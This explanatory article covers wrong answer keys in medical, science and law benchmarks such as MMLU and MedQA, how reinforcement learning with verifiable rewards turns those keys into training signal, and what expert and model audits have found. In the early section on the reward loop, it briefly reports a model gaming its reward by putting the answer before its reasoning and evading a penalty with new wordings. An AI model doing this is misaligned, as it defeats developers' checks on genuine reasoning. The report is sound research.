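# Wrong answer keys in medical, science and law question sets, and what reinforcement learning does with them

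## How does an exam answer key become a training reward?

An answer key is the set of answers that an exam or a dataset records as correct. Developers of AI language models use answer keys to score finished models and, in recent years, to train them. This training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model answers exam questions many times, a program rewards the answers that match the key, and the training procedure makes those answers more likely. RLVR does not check whether the key is correct. Audits, in which experts, models or both systematically re-examine a dataset's questions and keys, have found wrong keys in medicine, science and law. A key is wrong when a recorded answer differs from the one a careful expert would defend.

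### One question through the loop

In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model at Microsoft Research on US medical licensing questions. One example in the paper describes a 23-year-old woman, 22 weeks pregnant, who has had burning on urination for a day but has no fever or tenderness over the kidneys. The question asks for the best treatment and offers ampicillin (A), ceftriaxone (B), ciprofloxacin (C), doxycycline (D), nitrofurantoin (E) or none of the above (F). The answer key lists E as correct.

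Training begins with the model answering this question several times. A language model picks each word by a weighted random draw, so the responses differ. One may go through the safety of each drug in pregnancy and settle on E, while another settles on ampicillin. Researchers call the model in training the policy, because they treat it as a probability distribution over possible responses, and they call each sampled response a rollout. They prompt the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its final answer inside another. A short program extracts the letter from the answer tags, compares it with the key and returns a number, which is the reward.

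In Zhang and colleagues' version, a matching letter scores 1, a different letter scores 0, and a response that breaks the required format scores −1. They also tried penalising wrong letters and found the model did slightly worse. *Med-U1* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, while *InfiMed2* (2026) combines format and accuracy in a ratio of 1 to 9. *Beyond Distillation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest scheme, giving 1 if the response ends with the right letter in a box and 0 otherwise.

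None of these schemes grades the medical reasoning, so a rollout that reaches E through a bad argument gets the same reward as one that reaches it through a good argument. Zhang and colleagues saw their model exploit this. Partway through training, it began to open its reasoning with the letter and add the justification afterwards. When they penalised this habit, it used other wordings that gave the answer away early.

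The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models had mostly relied on a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer. The Tulu team replaced it with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, and applied it to mathematics problems and to instructions that a program can check. Exam answer keys were soon used in the same way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the reasoning model that made the method popular, lists 22,000 multiple-choice science questions among its training data. Nearly half are in chemistry, and a small remainder covers subjects such as health and medicine. The reward for all of them depends only on whether the chosen option matches the answer key.

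Medical developers have used the same method. The *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) lists 27,000 medical exam questions with a reward for an exact match. *Medmarks* (2026) describes a trial run that gives the model a point for each correct choice on questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

### From rewards to an update

A reward of 1 means little until the training procedure has something to compare it with. If the policy already answers a question correctly every time, another correct answer teaches it nothing. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, makes the comparison within the group of rollouts sampled for one question. Each rollout i gets an advantage, a measure of how much better its reward is than the group's average:

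A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Liu and colleagues use eight rollouts per question, as does *InfiMed2*, while *DeepSeek-R1* uses sixteen and *DeepSeekMath* uses sixty-four.

Suppose the policy produces eight rollouts for the pregnant patient, and six choose nitrofurantoin while two choose ampicillin. An answer that matches the key earns 1 and a miss earns 0, so the mean reward is 6/8 = 0.75. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25, about 0.433. Each match therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433, about +0.58, and each miss has (0 − 0.75)/0.433, about −1.73. The eight advantages sum to zero, and each miss counts for more than each match because misses are rarer.

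The training step then applies that single number to every token (word or word fragment) in the rollout, adjusting the model's weights so that the tokens of the six matching responses become more probable and those of the other two less probable. To limit the change, GRPO stops rewarding further movement in a token's probability once it has moved too far from its old value. The original version also adds a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of itself. The next time the question appears, the policy is somewhat more likely to choose E.

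The less often the policy already matches the key, the stronger the push a match gets. If only one of the eight rollouts had chosen E, its advantage would have been about +2.65, and each of the seven others would have had about −0.38. If all eight match, or none does, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes no signal. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe such groups as common even when the checking is perfect. Liu and colleagues sampled five answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for each of 10,178 US licensing questions before any training. The model matched the key all five times on 1,970 questions and never on 4,393, so a group of five would have given no signal on more than six questions in ten at that point.

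Some RLVR work, including that of Zhang and colleagues and the Tulu team, uses an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and measures each rollout against that prediction. Both algorithms use the key only to check whether the model's letter matches it. Neither accounts for how reliable the key is, so the calculation is the same whether E is right or wrong.

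### Where the questions and keys come from

Six datasets recur in this literature. Three are medical and come with a training split, a portion that their makers set aside for training.

MedQA takes its questions from medical board exams. The questions in its US part, which RLVR studies generally use, describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or the next step in care. Zhang and colleagues count 10,178 questions for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for testing.

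MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams and is far larger, with 182,822 training questions by Liu and colleagues' count. Its questions are shorter, and *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) describes each as covering a single fact from one of 21 subjects. The answer key for the official test split is not public, so researchers usually report scores on the validation split.

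PubMedQA is built from published studies rather than exams. Each item gives a research question and a study's abstract, and asks for yes, no or maybe. Experts labelled the 500 test questions, but a program made the 211,268 training questions that Liu and colleagues collected. It turned abstracts into yes/no questions and assigned the answers from negation cues in the text. Liu and colleagues left PubMedQA out of their final training set after finding that adding a sample of it lowered the average score, which they attributed to noisy and uninformative questions. The answer keys may have contributed, but the sample was also easy, and the model had learned most of what it could from it after about 20 steps, so the drop is weak evidence about the keys.

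The other three serve mainly as tests. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test now called MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including professional medicine and professional law. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam. The answer keys presumably came from the same sources, so their quality probably varied by source. MMLU has no training split. Five questions per subject serve as worked examples for the prompt, 1,540 are for tuning settings, and 14,079 make up the test.

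Specialists wrote new questions and answers for GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. GPQA covers graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, with questions meant to be hard to answer by searching the web. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, covers many academic fields and mixes multiple-choice and short-answer questions. A specialist's key should be better than one from a practice website, but fewer people can notice a mistake in a harder question.

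### Key errors and checker errors

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, split the reward into two parts, the recorded answer and the function that compares a response with it. Either part can fail, so a reward can be wrong even when the answer key is right.

In the example of the pregnant patient, if a rollout ends with the word "nitrofurantoin" and no letter, a strict program finds nothing to extract and withholds the reward. The key and the answer are both right, so the fault is in the checker. If the dataset had instead recorded C, ciprofloxacin, the program would reward rollouts that chose the wrong drug, even though it extracted and compared the letters correctly.

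Checkers can make errors very often when answers take many forms. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they accept only 86 to 93% of right ones, and only 35 to 58% on general-science questions. In one audit they cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and most of these had been rejected because of a difference in language, formatting or notation. The same problem affects test scores. The Tulu team found that extracting answers more flexibly sometimes raised reported scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points, with no change to the models or the keys.

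Multiple choice removes most of the difficulty of checking answers, because the grader only has to compare two letters. The *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* describes using exact matching for exam questions, but adding a second model to the rules for open-ended diagnoses because simple matching often fails to recognize synonyms. A larger share of any remaining error in the reward for multiple-choice questions therefore probably comes from the answer key.

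The two faults also need different repairs. Zhu and Kang regard checker errors as engineering problems that developers can often fix, and errors in the recorded answers as the persistent bottleneck. That seems right for exam data. One change to an extraction rule fixes every question at once, but a wrong key stays wrong until someone who knows the subject checks that question. The policy can also adapt harmlessly to a strict checker by learning to write the letter where the program looks for it, but when the key is wrong, it can earn the reward only by giving the wrong answer.

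### Two uses of a key, two kinds of damage

A wrong key in a test set takes a point from a model that answers correctly and gives one to a model that repeats the mistake. On MedQA's 1,273 test questions, each such point is worth about 0.08 percentage points, which hardly mattered when models missed hundreds of questions but matters more now. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models in September 2026, and the best scored 94.7% on MedQA. About 67 of its answers therefore differed from the key, and wherever the key was wrong, a correct answer was counted as a mistake. These errors affect only the score, not the model, so anyone who has kept the model's answers can mark them again with a corrected key.

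A wrong key in a training set changes which answers the procedure rewards, and this alters the model's weights. How many times each key is used depends on the run. Zhang and colleagues went through their questions ten times and *InfiMed2* went through its own three times, so any wrong key was used again on every pass. Liu and colleagues trained on 300 batches of 64 questions, which covers their 19,178 questions about once. Correcting a key afterwards does not change a model that has already trained on it, so the developers would have to train again.

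MedQA is used for both training and testing, and its training and test questions come from the same kind of exam. If the answer keys for both sets contain the same outdated treatment recommendation, training on it could raise the model's test score while making its medical advice worse.

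## How many answers in MMLU are wrong?

About 1.4% of the questions in MMLU have a wrong key, and about 6.5% are defective. A defective question can't be marked fairly because its key is wrong, it is unclear or out of date, or it has no correct option or several. Both estimates are based on *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), an audit that sorted the errors by type, counted them by subject, and produced a re-examined set of questions called MMLU-Redux. The YouTube channel AI Explained and a blog post had already pointed out some of the errors in 2023.

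### How the audit worked

Fourteen experts, all among the paper's authors, checked 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject. Wherever they could find the textbook quiz or practice exam that a question came from, they compared MMLU's version with the original. The first version of the paper covered 3,000 questions in 30 subjects. For the version published at the NAACL conference in 2025, Gema and colleagues extended the audit to all 57 subjects and 5,700 questions.

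They measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters when most questions are fine. Two annotators who each flagged a random 6% of questions would still agree on about 89% of them, because both would pass nearly everything, but their kappa would be about zero.

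The annotators put each question through the same checks in the same order and gave it one label, for the first check it failed. In the first 30 subjects, 258 questions failed:

1. Is the question clear? In 85 cases it was not. One item in logical fallacies is only a short argument concluding that someone called Timothy is inedible because he is spoiled. The source told students to name the fallacy, but MMLU's version lacks that instruction.
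2. Are the options clear? In 24 cases they were not. Two astronomy questions lost the formatting of their exponents, so that 10 to the power of 16 became 1016.
3. Is any option correct? In 30 cases none was. An example from professional psychology, one of the subjects added in 2025, has no correct option because a copying error turned 0.12 into 0.42.
4. Is only one option correct? In 35 cases several were. A formal logic question accepts "(F and L) and not C" but rejects "F and L and not C", which means the same thing.
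5. Does the key match the correct option? In 84 cases it did not. A virology question asks for the best way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks. The textbook's answer is to rebuild medical infrastructure and train staff, but MMLU's key is to send EU and US army teams to West Africa.

Only the last group has wrong keys in the strict sense, and it makes up about a third of the total. The order of the checks may slightly understate its size, since a badly worded question that also had a wrong key would count only as badly worded. The 30 questions with no correct option also have wrong answers recorded in the dataset, although there is no right letter to replace them with.

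### From 9% to 6.49%

People quote two different error rates from this audit. In 2024, Gema and colleagues wrote that more than 9% of their sample was defective, although the counts in their table add up to 8.6%. They later estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are defective. The estimate fell mostly because of which subjects they checked. The first 30 subjects included the three worst (virology, logical fallacies and college chemistry). In the 27 subjects added later, only about 3% of the questions were defective. Across all 57 subjects, the annotators found 338 defective questions out of 5,700, or 5.9%.

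That 5.9% counts every subject equally, because each supplied 100 questions. MMLU's subjects differ greatly in size, though, so an estimate for the whole test has to weight each subject's rate by its number of questions:

p = Σ(N_s × p_s) / ΣN_s

In this formula, N_s is the number of questions in subject s, and p_s is the share of its audited questions that were defective. For example, clinical knowledge has 265 questions and a defect rate of 1%, while professional law has 1,534 questions and a rate of 18%. The plain average of the two rates is 9.5%. The weighted average is 15.5%, because the expected number of defective questions is 2.65 in clinical knowledge and about 276 in professional law, or about 279 out of 1,799 in total.

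Weighting the 57 subjects by their share of the test raises the estimated error rate from 5.9% to 6.49%, because professional law makes up about 11% of the test but less than 2% of the audited sample. The weighted estimate depends heavily on the 100 law questions in that sample, and sampling error in law alone could move it by about 0.8 percentage points either way.

Applying the weighting only to wrong answer keys gives 1.42%, or roughly 200 of MMLU's approximately 14,000 questions. The 6.49% figure covers all defective questions, about 900 of them, so citing it as the share of wrong answers overstates that share more than fourfold.

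### Medicine and the sciences

The table shows the results for medical and science subjects, per 100 audited questions. The last column gives the plausible range for the wrong-key rate across the whole subject, given a sample of 100. The range is calculated with Wilson's formula, which also works when the number of wrong keys is close to zero.

| Subject | Sound | Wrong key | Other defect | 95% interval for wrong keys |
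|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 43 | 33 | 24 | 25–43% |
| College medicine | 96 | 1 | 3 | 0.2–5.4% |
| Anatomy | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.2–5.4% |
| Clinical knowledge | 99 | 0 | 1 | 0–3.7% |
| Professional medicine | 99 | 0 | 1 | 0–3.7% |
| Medical genetics | 100 | 0 | 0 | whole subject audited |
| College chemistry | 75 | 21 | 4 | whole subject audited |
| High school chemistry | 99 | 0 | 1 | 0–3.7% |
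| College biology | 98 | 1 | 1 | 0.2–5.4% |
| Conceptual physics | 95 | 4 | 1 | 1.6–9.8% |
| High school physics | 97 | 2 | 1 | 0.6–7.0% |
| College physics | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 of 102 audited |

High school biology had five defective questions, three of them apparently due to copying errors. In one, only "0" remained of the correct option.

Most reports of this audit mention Virology, usually with the figure of 57%. That is the share of defective questions, with an interval of 47 to 66%. The share with a wrong key is 33%. (The paper's text gives 30%, but the counts in its appendix add up to 100 only with 33.) Of the other 24 defective questions, 14 were unclear, 2 had unclear options, 4 had no correct option and 4 had several.

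The intervals for virology are too wide because Wilson's formula assumes a sample from a very large pool, and MMLU has only 166 virology questions. Correcting for that narrows the wrong-key range to about 27–39%. Even if every unaudited question had a correct key, a fifth of the subject's keys would be wrong.

Virology and college chemistry together contain under 2% of MMLU's questions but, by these estimates, more than a third of its wrong keys. In 500 audited questions from the other five medical subjects, the annotators found two wrong keys and five other defects. The pooled key error rate for those subjects is therefore 0.4%, with an interval of about 0.1 to 1.4%. Professional medicine, which draws on sample questions for the US medical licensing exam, had one defective question, which was unclear because MMLU left out the original's photograph.

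The low error count that Gema and colleagues report for clinical subjects is better evidence that MMLU's makers copied the questions correctly than that a panel of doctors would agree with every key. Comparing a question with its source is a good way to catch copying errors, but it cannot show that the source was wrong or that practice has since changed. Catching those faults takes someone who knows the subject well, and Gema and colleagues acknowledge that the range of subjects in MMLU would probably call for a wider variety of experts.

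### Where the errors came from

The students who collected MMLU's questions didn't document the process well enough for anyone to trace every error. Many of the errors that the auditors could explain were made in copying. Some college chemistry questions ran over several lines in the original, and part of the question ended up as option A while option D was lost. Other questions came from practice exams with five options, one of which was dropped because MMLU allows only four. In some cases the dropped option was the correct answer.

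Some keys differ from the source for no visible reason. College chemistry has several, and virology probably does too. Many of the virology questions with wrong keys are easy, such as picking the word for a disease that spreads worldwide, and most come from the online quiz of a single textbook, *Human Virology*. The textbook's authors are unlikely to have got those wrong. Gema and colleagues suspect a fault in extracting the answers. That would also explain why so many errors are in one subject, because an extraction fault can corrupt a whole batch of keys at once, whereas mistakes by individual question writers should be spread more evenly.

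Unclear questions often result from lost context, because a question written as part of a set may not make sense alone. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that MMLU does not include, and a high school biology question refers to question 15 for details of a squirrel population. In business ethics, questions that should list several statements include only the last one.

A smaller group of errors was already in the source. The faulty formal logic questions mostly come from a publisher's study website, and the auditors ruled out copying as the cause. Other questions are defective because their answers depend on time or place. One astronomy question no longer has a correct answer because of later discoveries, and a foreign policy question asks how many states are likely to have nuclear weapons "right now". Law and accounting questions depend on US rules that they don't mention.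 One reputable source supported the key for a question about perceived corruption in Ethiopian political parties in 2013, and another contradicted it. Changing the answer letter would not fix a question like that, so a careful editor would have to rewrite it or drop it.

### What happened to the rankings

To see how the errors affected test results, Gema and colleagues compared ten models on the five subjects with the most defects, first with all 100 questions and then with only the sound ones. The scores came from HELM MMLU, a leaderboard that Mai and Liang (2024) introduced in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*. HELM MMLU uses the same simple prompts for every model and publishes the raw predictions, so anyone can re-mark them.

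The ten models scored between 53 and 56% on the full set of virology questions, but between 84 and 93% on the 43 sound ones. A model that gave the true answer every time could have scored at most 67% on the full set, because it would have lost the 33 points that depended on wrong keys. The original scores made it look as if the leading models of early 2024 barely knew virology, when they knew it fairly well. In college chemistry, every model gained between 7 and 13 points.

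Gema and colleagues put more emphasis on the rankings, but the evidence for those is much weaker. Their main example is Palmyra X v3, a model from the company Writer, which moved from fourth to first in virology. But six of the ten models had tied at 56% on the original questions, so its fourth place meant little. On the cleaned questions it tied for first with Google's PaLM 2, each with 40 correct answers out of 43. The last-place model had 36, only four fewer. The 2024 paper gives no error bars, and a different random sample of questions could easily have reordered the table. In college chemistry, Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4o by one question out of 75.

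At least one published figure must be wrong. In human sexuality, 17 of the 100 audited questions were defective, and GPT-4's score reportedly fell from 91% to 43% when these were removed. But if the model answered 91 questions correctly, removing 17 would leave at least 74 correct answers out of 83, or 89%.

Most models did worse on defective questions than on sound ones, as one would expect, but in formal logic and professional law some did as well or better. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised these questions and their keys during their original training on web text, which is plausible because the questions are freely available online. But most of the defective questions in those two subjects have several correct options, so a model can also match the key through ordinary reasoning and some luck. Questions with wrong keys would test memorisation better, because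 sound reasoning would not lead a model to the recorded answer, but the audit found only three of them in the two subjects combined.

### Later checks

Developers now use the cleaned questions in place of the originals. The documentation for EvalScope, a tool for testing language models, describes a version of MMLU-Redux with corrected answers in all 57 subjects. In the first release, the annotators labelled the errors but left MMLU's keys unchanged.

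MMLU-Redux is widely used, but some later work that appears to confirm its findings relies on the same labels. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) used a random sample of MMLU questions to test an automatic method for finding suspect ones. Of the 373 sampled questions that also appear in MMLU-Redux, the MMLU-Redux annotators had marked 9 (2.4%) as flawed. That is well below the 5.9% in the full audit, but both figures come from the same annotators, so the difference doesn't show whether they were right.

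*Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, audited its test sets by collecting every question that at least one strong model had missed and passing these to several judges. It removed 935 of the 15,675 questions (6.0%) in Dialectal-Arabic-MMLU, which has questions in five Arabic dialects. For about half of the removed questions, at least two judges attributed the problem to the answer key.

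The total is close to the 6.49% for MMLU, but wrong keys make up a larger part of it, at nearly 3% of all questions. The two results are not directly comparable because translation can introduce errors, one bad question can count five times, and a method that starts with questions models got wrong will find wrong keys more readily than vague questions that models guessed correctly. The report also cites an estimate that wrong keys limit the best achievable score on ArabicMMLU, a separate test, to about 96%.

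*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) examined 20,986 test questions and found that makers of new benchmarks often copy answer keys from older ones without checking them. Some wrong keys from MMLU-Pro, a harder test built partly from MMLU's questions, reappeared unchanged in later datasets. A correction to MMLU-Redux does not fix those copies, and a developer who uses one may not know where its questions came from.

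## How often are medical licensing-exam keys wrong?

In the test split of MedQA, the set of US licensing questions, about 2.9% of the keys are wrong and 7.4% of the questions are defective. Both figures count only the questions on which panels of three doctors agreed unanimously. By a rough calculation, doctors judging alone rejected the key about five times as often, so the rate depends heavily on how many doctors must agree. Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024) collected these judgements at Google for *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, which tested a family of medical models called Med-Gemini. The best of these models scored 91.1% on MedQA, a record at the time.

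### Eighteen doctors relabel MedQA

A doctor who sees the recorded answer first may be too ready to accept it. A doctor who never sees it may disagree only because they don't know the answer. Saab and colleagues therefore asked their raters, 18 US primary care physicians, to go through each question in two steps:

1. The doctor read the question and its four options, and selected every option that seemed appropriate, or none. The doctor also reported whether the question mentioned something missing, such as a figure or a lab result, and whether having it would change the answer.
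2. The doctor then saw MedQA's key, and could keep the first answer or change it.

If the final answer left out the key, the rating counted as a vote that the key was wrong. If the final answer included more than one option, the rating counted as a vote that the question was ambiguous.

At least three doctors rated each of the 1,273 questions. For every question, Saab and colleagues drew three ratings at random and recorded a fault only if all three agreed on it. They repeated the draw 1,000 times. On average, 3.8% of the questions lacked necessary information, 2.9% (about 37 questions) had a wrong key, and 0.7% were ambiguous.

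The draws allowed repeats, so one doctor could fill two or three seats on a committee. If only one doctor out of three had rejected a key, 1 committee in 27 would still reject it unanimously, and if two had, 8 in 27 would. The number of keys that every doctor rejected is therefore probably a little below 37.

Saab and colleagues support these exclusions by citing high agreement between raters. When raters judged whether a key was wrong, their individual ratings matched the unanimous vote 87.6% of the time. But that figure includes agreement by chance. A doctor who accepted all 1,273 keys without reading the questions would have matched the vote about 97% of the time.

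The agreement figure is more useful for estimating how often a single doctor rejected a key. Because the committee had to be unanimous to reject a key, a member could disagree with its verdict only by rejecting a key that a colleague accepted. That happened in 12.4% of cases. Everyone rejected the key in another 2.9%, so a single doctor rejected the key about 15% of the time.

Many of those rejections were probably mistakes by the doctor. The raters were generalists answering questions from many specialties, they averaged a little over four minutes per question, and nobody had told them to look anything up. Different doctors' answers to the same question overlapped by only about 50% on average before they saw the key, and by about 75% afterwards. The key may have reminded some doctors of a fact they had forgotten, while others may have deferred to it. Deference would hide wrong keys and make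 the 2.9% figure too low, whereas gaps in knowledge that all three doctors shared would make it too high.

The rate is still much higher than the 0.4% that Gema and colleagues found in five of MMLU's medical subjects. But they relied heavily on comparing keys with their sources, whereas the MedQA raters had to judge the medical content.

### What happened to Med-Gemini's score

Removing the questions with missing information or wrong keys raised Med-Gemini's score from 91.1% to 91.8%. Using a majority vote instead of a unanimous one raised the score to 92.9%, but discarded up to 20.9% of the test. Most of the improvement came from removing wrong keys.

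The first increase, from 91.1% to 91.8%, is smaller than one might expect. Med-Gemini missed about 113 questions on the full test, and about 97 of the roughly 1,188 that remained after 6.7% were removed. The 85 removed questions therefore included only about 16 of its misses. Even if all 16 were on the 37 questions with wrong keys, Med-Gemini must have chosen the recorded answer on the other 21 or so.

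So the model gave the same answer as the key on more than half of the questions where the committee of doctors unanimously rejected the key. Those keys may have been right and the doctors wrong, or the model may have learned the exam's mistakes from MedQA's training questions, on which Saab and colleagues had trained it. The published results do not show which explanation is correct.

### The questions that every model missed

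Nananukul and Kejriwal instead started from the answers that twelve models from six developers each gave to 3,076 questions. The questions were the MedQA test split, 1,000 validation questions from MedMCQA, the 500 expert-labelled questions in PubMedQA, and 303 from MedBullets, a bank of clinical cases for people preparing for the US exams. All twelve models matched the key on 1,448 questions, and all twelve missed it on 107.

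On 94 of those 107 questions, at least eight of the twelve models chose the same option, which the key marked wrong. Models that lacked the knowledge would probably give more varied answers, so the agreement is a reason to suspect the key. But the models could also have learned the same mistake from overlapping web text, or the option could have been wrong but very plausible.

Of the 107 questions, 42 came from PubMedQA (8.4% of its sample), 48 from MedMCQA (4.8%), 5 from MedBullets (1.7%) and 12 from MedQA (0.9%). The doctors' committees rejected roughly 37 MedQA keys, well above 12, so at least one model must have chosen the recorded answer on most of those 37 questions. This only weakly supports the keys, because some of the twelve models were fairly poor and could have matched a wrong key by luck.

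Nananukul and Kejriwal describe three common patterns among the 107. Some MedMCQA questions have garbled options. One about a child's molar has the option "All buccal cusp are fo same size> all lingual cusp are of same size". In other questions, the most natural reading supports the models' answer instead of the key. The third pattern is in PubMedQA, where the answer can depend on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". One question asks whether an ultrasound measure predicts the outcome of fertility treatment better than age and a hormone level. The key is "maybe", but all twelve models answered "yes".

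PubMedQA scores have also barely moved in three years. GPT-4 reached 81.2% in 2023 and the best of the 2026 models reached 81.6%, while the best MedQA score rose from 86.5% to 94.7%. Nananukul and Kejriwal put the human expert score on PubMedQA at 78%. Scores would probably plateau like this if many of the keys depended on a judgement that another careful reader could make differently.

### A model checks the keys

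Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, audit 612 answer keys. These covered the 107 questions that all twelve models missed, 445 on which the four best models disagreed, and 60 drawn at random from those that every model solved. They shuffled the questions together and showed the auditor only the question, the options and the key. The auditor chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined every flagged question, and a flag stood only if the reviewer also rejected the key.

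| Group | Questions | Flags upheld | Wrong key | Outdated key | Equally good alternative | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 65 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| Best four models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| Solved by all twelve models | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second reviewer upheld 125 of the 136 original flags, or 4.1% of all 3,076 questions. Only 25 of the 125, or 0.8% of all questions, had keys that were wrong or outdated. The other 100 were ambiguous or had a second answer as good as the recorded one.

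The audit also gives some idea of how far agreement between models can be trusted. On 94 questions, at least eight models had agreed on an answer other than the key, and the flag was upheld for 59 of them. For the other 35, more than a third, the auditor or the reviewer accepted the key. If those keys were right, most of the models had made the same mistake.

No doctor checked these verdicts, and Nananukul and Kejriwal say the questions need review and are not confirmed errors. The auditing model came from a developer that made none of the twelve models, but it was probably trained on much of the same text and could share their mistakes. The closest thing to an outside check came from a licensed veterinarian the researchers had hired for a different job, reviewing 50 of a grading model's verdicts on free-text answers. The veterinarian said two of the 50 answer keys looked wrong, which is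 too few to estimate an error rate.

Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged. The only change was that one of two tied DeepSeek models moved 0.3 points ahead of the other. The stable ranking is unsurprising, because about half of the removed questions had earned no model a point, and removing those could not change the order. Bad keys can therefore make a whole group of models look worse than it is without changing which one ranks first.

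### Doctors who never saw the key

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, gave clinicians much more time and did not show them the key. They wanted expert comments on flawed AI answers, for research on how people can supervise AI systems, so they looked for MedQA questions that were hard for a version of GPT-4. GPT-4's answer differed from the key on 255 of the 319 questions they chose. Two clinicians answered each question. The clinicians could search the web and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. Neither clinician gave the key's answer on 97 questions (30%).

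Recchia and colleagues set those 97 questions aside as unreliable but did not call their keys wrong. Both clinicians might have gotten a hard question wrong, or the disagreement might reflect differences between British and American practice, since most of the second clinicians worked in the UK.

Another reason not to count the 97 questions as wrong keys is that the two clinicians would often miss the same question by chance. The first clinician matched the key on 52% of the questions and the second on about 54%. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 22% of the questions, or 71 of the 319. The remaining 26 or so suggest a shared cause, which could be a wrong key, a hard question, or GPT-4's written answer, which both clinicians could see.

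GPT-4's answer seems to have influenced the first clinician. For the last 170 questions, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of this set right. The first clinician's agreement with GPT-4 then fell from 69% to 58%, and agreement with the key rose from 46% to 58%. The share of questions on which neither clinician matched the key fell from 37% to 25%. This was not a controlled experiment, because the two batches contained different questions, but a warning about the model should not have affected the quality of the keys.

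The evidence that national differences mattered is weaker. One of the second clinicians had passed all the US licensing exams and matched the key on 57% of 35 questions, while the others in that group matched it on 51 to 59%. With only 35 questions, though, a moderate advantage from American training could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Faults that anyone can see

Some questions have defects that can be recognised without debating the medicine. For *Medmarks*, a practising physician read samples from several datasets and commented on whether each question was clear, answerable and correctly keyed. One MedMCQA question asks for the blade angle for cleaning below the gums, but its four options are just the letters A, B, C and D. Another begins "Blockers are indicated in", which the physician took to mean beta-blockers. A third asks for the concentration of tropicamide, a drug that widens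 the pupil, and offers 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 without units.

The last two look like conversion errors. A Greek letter may have disappeared from the first, and a spreadsheet may have turned 1% into 0.01 in the second. If so, the recorded answers may still be right, and restoring the text would repair the questions. The blade-angle question can't be repaired without its source, because a model can match that key only by guessing or remembering it.

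The MedQA examples have lost information too. One describes a 23-year-old woman who is embarrassed about her nails and asks what else the doctor is likely to find, but the photograph it refers to is missing. Questions like this belong to the 3.8% that Saab and colleagues' committees marked as incomplete. *Medmarks* gives examples of the kinds of fault but doesn't report how common they are.

### Why these rates cannot be averaged

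The shares in these studies run from zero to more than 60%, mainly because the researchers chose their questions differently. Suppose that e is the share of wrong keys in a whole exam, h is the chance that a model misses the key when the key is wrong, and m is the chance that it misses when the key is right. Among the questions that the model misses, the share with wrong keys is:

e × h / (e × h + (1 − e) × m)

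An auditor could report very different error rates for the same exam, depending on which questions they check. If 3% of the keys are wrong, and a model misses 90% of the questions with wrong keys and 10% of those with correct keys, then wrong keys account for 22% of its misses. For a better model that misses only 3% of the correctly keyed questions and still misses 90% of the others, the figure is 48%. Among the questions the first model gets right, only about 0.3% have wrong keys.

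This is why Nananukul and Kejriwal's auditor upheld flags on 61% of the questions that every model missed, 13% of those that divided the best models, and none of those that every model solved. Pooling the three groups gives 20%, but this doesn't estimate the rate in any of the four datasets. The FindTheFlaws figure of 30% has the same problem, because GPT-4 had missed four-fifths of its questions.

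Gema and colleagues could correct for uneven sampling in MMLU by weighting each subject by its size, but that does not work here because Nananukul and Kejriwal audited none of the 1,076 questions that fall between their three groups. Some of those may be especially suspect, such as any on which the four best models agreed on an answer other than the key and a weaker model happened to match the key. Nananukul and Kejriwal found no faults in the 60 questions they checked from the 1,448 that every model solved, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% in that group, or 87 questions.

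Saab and colleagues avoided this problem by having doctors rate every question in the test split. Their figure of 2.9% is therefore the best of these for MedQA, though the doctors' own knowledge limits its accuracy.

### Wrong from the start or out of date

Some keys were wrong from the start, such as the MMLU answer that army teams should be sent to prevent Ebola. Others were correct until medical guidance changed. A careful expert would reject both kinds today, but an outdated key will still match its original source.

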